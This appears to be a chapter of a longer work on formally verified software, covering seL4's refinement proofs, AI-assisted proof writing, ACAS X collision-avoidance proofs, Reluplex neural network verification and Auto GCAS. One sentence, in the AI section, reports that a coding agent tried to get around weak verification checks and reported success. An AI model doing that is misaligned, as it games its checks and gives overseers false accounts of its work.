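A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) explain the original proof, which connects three descriptions of the same kernel. They wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof.

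The 4,900-line abstract specification describes what the kernel does. The kernel's scheduler decides which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next. The specification allows it to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to leave the processor idle.

The executable model describes how the kernel carries out its operations. A tool generated it from a working prototype written in the programming language Haskell. In this model, the scheduler's choice of thread is fully determined. The scheduler searches queues of threads in order of priority and rotates among threads of equal priority.

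The third description is the C code that runs on the machine. The team wrote its 8,700 lines by hand to make it fast. They gave Isabelle an exact definition of what each C statement does so they could prove theorems about the program itself.

The argument that links the descriptions is called refinement. One description refines another if it never does anything that the other forbids. Write s for a state of the more detailed description, σ for a state of the more abstract one, and R(s, σ) for "these two states match". For every operation, the team proved that

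if R(s, σ) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(s′, σ′)

If both descriptions start in matching states, any sequence of operations can take the detailed one only to states that the abstract one allows. Suppose threads 1 and 2 are ready and thread 3 is blocked. The specification allows running thread 1, running thread 2 or idling. The model picks thread 1, which has the highest priority, and the C code has to find it by following pointers through a list. If an out-of-date pointer could lead the code to thread 3, no permitted abstract step would match, and the proof would fail at that point.

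Klein and colleagues proved that the model refines the specification and that the C code refines the model, so the C code also refines the specification. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel can never crash or get stuck in an endless loop. The theorem covers any behavior by the programs running on top of the kernel, including malicious behavior.

The team proved more than 150 invariants, facts that must be true before and after every operation. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Proving the invariants took 80% of the effort on the first link.

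Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and methods and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C, and according to Fisher and colleagues it was about 480,000 lines by 2017. Student projects and work on a second version had already found 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

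### Why a proved core can protect unproved code

A program running on seL4 can act on an object only if it holds a capability, a token that refers to that one object and lists what the holder may do with it. The token used in the PocketOS deletion had no such limits.

Later theorems show that capabilities prevent any component from ever gaining more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or from changing data unless the policy permits it. In a suitably configured system, they also prevent components from learning about one another without permission. The theorems hold even if a component is badly written, so an engineer can run a copy of Linux full of unknown bugs next to the flight software, and the kernel will confine the damage.

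On the quadcopter's mission computer, one component handles the radio. A second decrypts each message, checks that it is authentic and passes it to the flight computer, which no other component can send anything to. A third contains Linux and the camera, and can exchange messages with the second but cannot access its memory. To show that only authentic commands reach the flight computer, the engineers need the kernel and the decryption component to be correct and the configuration to match this design. They don't need to assume anything about Linux or trust the radio component, since an attacker who took over the radio component could only inject messages that would fail the check.

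Boeing reached a similar design in stages. Its engineers first moved all the old mission software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into separate virtual machines with limited links between them. They then rewrote the communication and mission-management parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, and left the camera software in Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that Boeing's engineers did most of this work and needed little help from verification researchers.

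### What the theorems take for granted

The operating assumptions for seL4, the φ in φ ⇒ ψ, are unusually explicit, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. About 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code must be correct. The hardware must behave as modeled. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality theorem leaves out timing channels, in which secrets leak through how long an operation takes. In 2009 the compiler also had to be correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code.

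The system's tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities must also be set up correctly. The HACMS researchers used a tool that generates the configuration from a design diagram, along with a proof that the two agree. A separate program installs the configuration at start-up. In 2018 the proof for that program still covered only a precise model of it, and the link to the overall security argument was informal. Knight Capital also relied on its servers being set up correctly, and its losses followed when the eighth was not.

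The requirements ψ also have gaps. A kernel that always left the processor idle would satisfy the scheduler's abstract specification, much as an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. seL4's executable model rules out such a kernel. Klein and colleagues accept the objection that a proved program has exactly the same bugs as its specification, but they reply that the specification is much easier to reason about and is a third of the size of the code when both are written in the same notation.

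More importantly for an autonomous aircraft, none of these theorems covers whether it makes good decisions. Every theorem about seL4 would still hold if the route planner flew the helicopter into a hillside. A compromised camera cannot alter the flight software, but it can send a false picture of the ground. The mission software checks the camera's data, but no theorem guarantees that it catches every plausible error.

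In the third phase, the team proved a property of the aircraft's behaviour. They added a geofence, a run-time monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and relied on seL4 to protect the monitor from tampering. Proofs about physical motion and neural networks need other methods, such as those used for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### Too costly and too narrow?

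Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of proving software correct. Eleven person-years is a lot of work for 10,000 lines of code. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Verified products also tend to arrive late and with fewer features.

Changing proved software can also take a lot of work. When Klein and colleagues added a system call that bundled several existing ones, they wrote it in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. But another change, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke many of the old invariants and took about a person-year to verify again. HACMS also dealt only with software errors, and security can fail for many other reasons, such as weak passwords and faulty hardware.

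Many systems can share one proved kernel, and most of the code that runs on it can remain unproved. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team repeating the work would need about 8 person-years to build the kernel and prove it correct, twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel with no assurance. They also cited an industry rule of thumb that high-level security certification costs $10,000 per line of code. Certifying seL4 would then cost $87 million and provide much less assurance than the proof. The proved kernel is also nearly as fast as an unproved one. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 passes a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

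Some independent evidence comes from CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. In 2011 John Regehr and his colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. As the theory predicts, the few in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware that the proof assumed. After six years of processor time, the team had found no error in the proved part that made CompCert generate wrong code.

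This reply answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about narrowness. Isolation works when a small component can enforce the property that matters, such as "only authentic commands reach the flight computer". *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concedes that isolation helps less when a property depends on too many trusted components, or on very large ones. A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, and the software that does this is large and essential. Isolating that software protects the rest of the car from its faults but does not make it better at recognising people.

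### AI and the cost of proving software

AI has begun to reduce the work needed to write proofs. Researchers often measure this by having a model write new proofs of seL4 theorems that people have already proved. An earlier system proved 88 of the 1,077 theorems in one such benchmark, about 8%. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved 77.6% of them. A language model suggests the next step, Isabelle tries it, and other tools repair failed steps and discard dead ends. When experts worked with the system, they wrote 71.1% less of the proof on average.

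In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough to run on a company's own machines, which matters if the code is secret. The model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from parts of seL4 that the project considers important. The best earlier result was 27.06%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems.

Because Isabelle rejects any faulty proof, a model that is often wrong wastes time but does not weaken the guarantee. The percentages somewhat overstate the systems' ability, because they count easy and hard theorems equally, and nearly 40% of one earlier seL4 test set needed only one-line proofs. If the 71.1% saving applied to all 11 person-years of the seL4 proof, about three would remain. That is optimistic, because those years also included working out which invariants to prove. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois,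 the company that created Ivory, makes the similar point that much of the day-to-day work with proof tools consists of choosing abstractions, analysing requirements and reorganising earlier proofs.

AI's results in mathematics don't carry over directly to software. A mathematician usually starts from a statement whose meaning is settled, and a proof of it is permanent. With a kernel, somebody has to decide what the theorem should say, and it may need a new proof whenever the program changes. These proofs also rely on hundreds of facts and techniques specific to the project. He and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, could not prove a seL4 theorem that takes a human expert three steps.

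An experiment in which an AI agent wrote both the programs and the proofs shows how much depends on that decision. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised a coding agent that produced 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and secure network protocols. A verification tool confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. These established that selected encryption routines compute the right result, but only that the rest of the code is free of run-time errors. Supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The proofs missed some critical defects, which were found only through tests with known answers, trials with other software or human review of the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success.

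As of May 2026, verified code was still so expensive to write that companies rarely used it in products, according to Yao's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which Max Tegmark supervised.

### Who uses seL4, and who asks for proof

By 2018 engineers were using seL4 in aerospace, autonomous aviation and networked devices. The Chinese electric-car maker NIO has since built it into its vehicle operating system. Proofcraft (2026), which extends and maintains seL4's proofs, reports two recent advances. In June 2026 it finished the main correctness proof, on one type of processor, for a version of seL4 that lets critical and less critical tasks share a computer under real-time deadlines, as cars require. In August it completed the security proofs for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors, including the confidentiality theorem, which had been missing until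 then.

Much of the money for this work comes from governments. Proofcraft's backers include DARPA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Cyberagentur. The managers of HACMS hoped that military buyers would require proofs, and that contractors would then use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* notes that the programme led to a clause in a US defence act, but the clause only told the Department of Defense to study such methods. DARPA is still making the case for these methods, and its *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* presents HACMS as the proof of concept.

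Car buyers have not asked for proved software. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway, with a journalist at the wheel, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. This is mixed evidence for Weld and Etzioni's claim, because the public demonstration forced a recall, but an ordinary software update that came with no guarantee was enough to keep the cars on the road.

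## ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system checked by proof

The HACMS proofs were about keeping attackers away from an aircraft's flight controls, not about where the aircraft flew. Keeping two aircraft apart requires guarantees about motion, which depend on how fast the aircraft are closing and how quickly a pilot reacts. Researchers have proved theorems of this kind for ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored as the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that all large airliners carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, when there is a risk of collision, tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

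Congress made TCAS compulsory after midair collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. The engineers who designed TCAS wrote its rules by hand and assumed that pilots would respond in a standard way. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this assumption failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller ordered the first crew to descend, and they did. TCAS did not reverse its instruction to the second crew, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but the Lincoln Laboratory team behind ACAS X wanted a design that allowed for unpredictable pilots from the start.

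### A table of advice computed in advance

ACAS X comes from a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Pynadath and Tambe used to allow for unpredictable actions. A state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. For each state and each possible advisory, the model gives the probability of every state that could come next, including those in which the pilot responds late. The designers then assign costs. A near collision costs a great deal and an alert costs a little, with extra charges for reversing or strengthening an earlier advisory. The expected cost J of being in state s is

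J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

where c is the immediate cost of action a, P is the probability that a leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best advisory is the a that gives the minimum.

Because J depends on later values of J, the computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an alert. In state A, one step before the meeting, the chance of a near collision is 20% without an alert and 2% with an instruction to climb. The expected penalties are 200 and 10 + 20 = 30, so the table stores "climb" and 30. In state B, the aircraft are farther apart, and the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%. The expected penalties are 5 without an alert and 10 + 1 = 11 with one, so the table stores "no alert" and 5. The computer then goes back another step. If an action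 leads to A 70% of the time and to B 30% of the time, its expected future penalty is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5.

In 2012 this calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second from noisy sensor data, looks up the costs of the likely states, and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

State B shows that the table accepts some risk to avoid needless alerts. Confusing or needless advice can make pilots distrust the system, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision. In their simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. But the table is optimal only for the model and costs that people chose, and the designers had not included approaches to parallel runways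 in the model. ACAS X did worse on those approaches, issuing 38% more advisories than TCAS.

### Where an advisory is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked the table against a separate model, a hybrid system that combines sudden events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion described by differential equations. The full table was too large for a direct proof, so they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

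For a downward advisory such as "Do not climb", the other aircraft, called the intruder, is in the safe region if, at every time t from now on,

|r(t)| > 500 feet or h(t) > 100 feet

Here r(t) is the horizontal distance, and h(t) is the intruder's height above the highest path that the advisory lets the pilot fly. Every other permitted path is lower, so it is farther below the intruder. For an upward advisory, the condition is the mirror image.

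The main theorem has the same φ ⇒ ψ form as the earlier guarantees. *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, a 2026 paper that reuses the proof, gives a compact version, which in plainer words is

start in the safe region ⇒ [ (advise or continue; steer; fly)* ] no near collision

The star means the sequence can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean the result holds after every possible run. A new advisory may appear only if the intruder is in that advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems.

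The assumptions φ are restrictive. There is only one intruder, which never changes its vertical speed, and both aircraft fly straight when seen from above. The pilot starts to comply within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes some of these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion. The proofs also now take less human work. The original took hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region.

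### A "Do not climb" that causes a near collision

One encounter that Jeannin and colleagues found shows how the condition works. Two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second. The table's advice is "Do not climb".

The two aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally from 17.5 to 22.5 seconds from now. If the pilot obeys at once and slows the climb from 33 feet per second at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second every second, the pilot's aircraft levels off after 4.1 seconds, having gained 33² / (2 × 8.04) ≈ 68 feet. The heights below are in feet above its starting altitude.

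| Seconds from now | Horizontal distance | Intruder's height | Height if the pilot keeps climbing | Height if the pilot obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 350 | 330 | 68 |
| 17.5 | 500 | 163 | 578 | 68 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 660 | 68 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 38 | 743 | 68 |

Without the advisory, the aircraft pass through the same altitude while they are still almost 2,000 feet apart, and the climbing aircraft then passes more than 400 feet above the intruder. With the advisory, the vertical gap is 95 feet when the dangerous period starts and 32 feet when one aircraft passes over the other. For "Do not climb" to be safe at these speeds, the intruder would have to start about 730 feet above the other aircraft, so that the gap was still more than 100 feet after 22.5 seconds. It starts only 600 feet above, which is outside the safe region. An instruction to keep climbing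 at the current rate or faster would have been safe.

ACAS X could still prevent the near collision by changing its advice in time, but this advisory created a new danger. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour through simulation, independently of the proof, and was already correcting it in a later version.

### Testing 648 billion states

Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with a development version of the table, which stored scores for 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory passed it.

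The first check covered the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory already active, and about 15 billion of them were counterexamples. The designers of ACAS X considered many of these false alarms. Early in an encounter, the system often gives a mild advisory that would not be safe forever, because it can issue a stronger one later if necessary. The requirement ψ was too strict for a system that also had to avoid bothering pilots.

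Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or later advisories can still make it safe. They proved a new theorem and checked all 648 billion states again. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above, and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest later advisory in either direction comes too late, but an immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

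Some counterexamples may be harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory passed the check. The comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and covered only the points stored in the table, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them. The check of the real table was therefore a very large test, although the theorems about safe regions were proved. Finding states that simulations might miss required both the proofs and the test, but neither established that ACAS X as a whole is safe.

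### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, gives one of five horizontal advisories: weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, or "clear of conflict". Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 internal units in six layers. It takes five inputs, including the distance to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores each advisory.

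Unlike a table, which has a finite number of entries, a network accepts a continuous range of inputs. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a wrong answer for an input between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that could rule out such errors.

Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes it along unchanged. If the sum is negative, the unit is off and its output is 0. In either case the unit follows a simple linear equation, but nobody knows in advance which equation applies. Take a network with one input x, two units and an output y:

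a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Can y ever exceed 1 if x is between −1 and 1? There are four cases.

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible values of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 |

In all four cases y is at most 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. But each added unit doubles the number of cases. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

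Reluplex avoids most of these cases by putting off the choice between on and off. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Suppose we want to know whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. To keep y = a + b true, it raises a to 0.5. Now a no longer equals max(0, x), because x is still 0, so it raises x to 0.5. Then b = max(0, −0.5) = 0, every equation holds, and Reluplex has found an answer without splitting into cases.

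On the real networks, Reluplex split a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It also tracked the range of each value. For example, if x must be at least 0.2, then a must be on and b must be off. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, these ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off. Reluplex can still be slow in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

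Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists. One property required that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether. Another required that, when the aircraft were far apart vertically and the last advisory was "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and its output differed from the table. The developers planned to retrain the network.

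A third property failed because the specification was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder was far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat the previous advisory.

These properties do not guarantee that the drone never collides. Proving that would require connecting the networks' advice to a model of motion, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions for ACAS X. Their program also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They checked that the rounding errors stayed small but did not prove that rounding could never produce a wrong answer.

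### What network verifiers can handle in 2026

Most leading tools now work with bounds on each unit's output. In the small network above, with x between −1 and 1, both a and b lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges shows only that y is at most 2. A better method tracks how each unit depends on x. Here, a is never above (1 + x)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and shows that y is at most 1, without checking separate cases. If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, the tool splits the problem and computes tighter bounds for each part.

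α,β-CROWN, which combines these steps on graphics processors, won the latest annual contest, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, now alongside image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, and vision transformers. Reluplex once spent more than 100 hours on a single property of 41 ACAS Xu networks, whereas the competition allows at most six hours for a whole benchmark. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the older approach to convolutional networks, a common design for processing images.

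A network's size is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. Most units may stay fixed on or off when the question covers only tiny changes to one image, but almost all of them could be either when it covers all possible images. Tools score nothing for a question they cannot settle in time, and a wrong answer cancels the points from 15 right ones. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

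Rounding is a problem here too. Under earlier rules, one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample that fell just outside the limits, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter about counterexamples, but many tools still assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run on rounded numbers. A proof may therefore not hold for the program on the aircraft when an input lies extremely close to the boundary between two answers.

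### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

Each input to ACAS Xu has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a few inequalities. A colour camera with a million pixels produces three million numbers, and engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians largely because no known formula picks out the combinations that show one. People vary in shape, posture and clothing, and may be half hidden behind a van.

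ACAS X largely avoids the problem of perception because most aircraft carry transponders, radios that reply to its signals and report the aircraft's altitude. Newer equipment, ADS-B, broadcasts a position from satellite navigation. Pedestrians don't carry transponders, and neither do some small aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected drones to detect those aircraft with cameras, infrared sensors and radar, which brings the problem back.

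Researchers often prove a narrower property instead. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

for every input x′. The expression on the left is the largest change to any single input number. The property matters because people can find adversarial inputs, which differ very slightly from a correctly labelled input but get a different label. At one of five points tested on an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so.

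For a photograph, such a proof rules out every attack that changes each pixel by no more than δ, including attacks nobody has thought of. But it doesn't establish that the original label was right. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust in this sense, but a car that relied on it would hit pedestrians.

The proof also covers only small neighbourhoods around the images that somebody chose to check, and the limits of these neighbourhoods have little to do with how people see. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and δ is 8. If a person in a dark coat in front of a white wall moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat may change by 170. The two pictures look identical to a driver, but the second is far outside the range of the proof, as are most changes caused by rain, shadows or a different camera angle. A δ large enough to include them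 wouldn't help, because the range would then also include pictures in which the person has disappeared.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which applies to all inputs at once, but could prove it only for small networks. Such a proof would not show that the network's labels are correct. To check the labels, developers of driverless cars depend on test images and miles driven. Another option is to leave the complex software unproved and monitor the vehicle's motion, as Auto GCAS does in fighter aircraft, but a monitor in a car still has to detect pedestrians.

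### After the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The jet's collision-avoidance system was working, but UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that its built-in altitude limits prevented it from telling the crew to climb or descend. Proving that a system's advisories are safe does not protect aircraft in situations where the system issues no advisories.

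ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, might have helped prevent the collision. In a simulation described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a developmental version on the helicopter cut the risk of a near collision by more than 50%, even with the airliner's altitude limits unchanged. The Air Current reported that the board then recommended for the first time that the FAA require ACAS X. The recommendation covers both new and existing aircraft, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by the pilots' union ALPA.

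Accidents have led people to ask for more automated advice in the cockpit, whereas Weld and Etzioni expected people to reject unsafe automation. Their claim is compatible with this history, because the automation is a remedy for human error and pilots remain in control. But the history does count against the further premise that only strong guarantees are credible, since Congress required TCAS about a decade before anyone published even a partial proof about it. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current, the risk of midair collisions had fallen by 90%, thanks in part to TCAS. That operating record, and simulations of TCAS's successor, ACAS X, have had more visible influence on policy than the proofs.

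The standards body RTCA published its standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018, but US rules still require TCAS. The Senate's ROTOR Act, which focused on ADS-B, fell one vote short in the House in February 2026 after the Pentagon withdrew its support, according to Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026). The House's rival bill, the ALERT Act, went further on collision avoidance. AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House* reports that the bill, as introduced, would have required ACAS Xa on certain turbine-powered aeroplanes and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace. A revised version set an end-of-2031 deadline for collision-avoidance systems on aeroplanes, and the House passed the bill by 396 votes to 10.

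On 17 November 2026, leaders from both chambers of Congress agreed in principle on a requirement for ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). It would apply to aircraft that must broadcast their position. The rules for military aircraft remain unsettled, and Congress has yet to pass the final text.

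## Auto GCAS, a system that takes the controls from fighter pilots

Unlike ACAS X, which can only advise, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft away from the ground and then hands back control. A hard turn in a fighter can make a pilot pass out by draining blood from the head, and at night or in cloud a pilot can lose track of which way is up. Either can cause the pilot to fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems sounded a warning, which didn't help if the pilot couldn't respond. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed Auto GCAS over nearly three decades, and it has been in service on F-16s since late 2014.

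### The last moment to pull up

The system combines the aircraft's navigation data with a digital map of the terrain, so it needs no new sensors. Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, describes the calculation in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The software takes the map's heights for an area ahead of the aircraft and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a single jagged line. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at 5 g (with lift of five times the aircraft's weight) and a climb. The autopilot flies the recovery only when the predicted path is about to touch the line.

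Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45° over flat ground at 800 feet per second, or about 475 knots. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give equations for an aircraft's motion in a pull-up. If the speed stays constant, those equations imply that the height lost before the aircraft levels off is

(V² / g) × ln[(N − cos γ) / (N − 1)]

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity (32.2 feet per second every second), γ is the dive angle and N is the strength of the pull, here 5. The first factor is about 19,900 feet and the logarithm is about 0.071, so the pull-up takes about 1,400 feet. If the delay and the roll take one second, they use up another 570 feet, for a total of 1,970. An aircraft that starts this dive at 5,000 feet would hit the ground in just under nine seconds, and the system has to take over after a little more than five.

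A simpler design would take over at a fixed height. The table shows what would happen at the same speed with a limit of 2,000 feet.

| Dive angle | Height lost in delay and roll (feet) | Height lost in pull-up (feet) | Lowest height for recovery (feet) | Takeover at 2,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 210 | 170 | 380 | about 8 seconds too early |
| 30° | 400 | 650 | 1,050 | over 2 seconds too early |
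| 45° | 570 | 1,400 | 1,970 | just in time |
| 60° | 690 | 2,340 | 3,030 | 1.5 seconds too late |

The fixed limit would interrupt safe, shallow dives and fail to save the pilot in a steep one. Skoog's team therefore measured safety by the number of seconds left before the recovery had to begin.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot's mission, and must prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, it moves the aircraft only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. Preventing collisions ranks below the mission because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, to drop bombs or fire guns, and nearly all of them pull out. A system that kept interrupting these dives would spoil many attacks for each life it saved, and pilots can switch it off.

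*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the engineers found out what pilots would tolerate. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results defined a "nuisance budget", the time within which the system has to act. It runs from the point where a takeover stops being annoying to the point where even the hardest recovery would only just clear the ground.

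Suppose the budget is 1.5 seconds. In the 45° dive, the aircraft falls about 850 feet in that time, so the takeover must begin between about 2,820 and 1,970 feet. If the map could be wrong by 300 feet, the system can act at 2,270 feet to allow for the error, and pilots won't mind. If the map could be wrong by 1,000 feet, the system would have to act at 2,970 feet to be sure of a rescue, which is above the 2,820-foot limit and which pilots would resent. The designers would have to accept either needless takeovers or some missed rescues, and given their order of priorities, they would accept the missed rescues. The design goal was to prevent up to 98% of the collisions in past accident records, which is an estimate rather than a success rate measured in service.

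Most of the evidence that the system works came from flight tests. Skoog reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries during 22 years of earlier development on a test F-16, including one that saved the aircraft in 1995. In later tests, crews flew toward a mountain peak with at least four seconds to spare, then reduced the margin in steps to no less than 1.5 seconds.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

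Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes in general terms. A main controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally operates the system. A backup controller can do only one thing, but it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A run-time monitor determines when to switch from one to the other. In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the main controller, and the backup performs the roll and pull-up.

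The guarantee depends on switching while the backup can still recover. Singletary and colleagues state this condition as a theorem. Write x for the aircraft's current state and define

m(x) = the smallest gap between the recovery path from x and the ground below it

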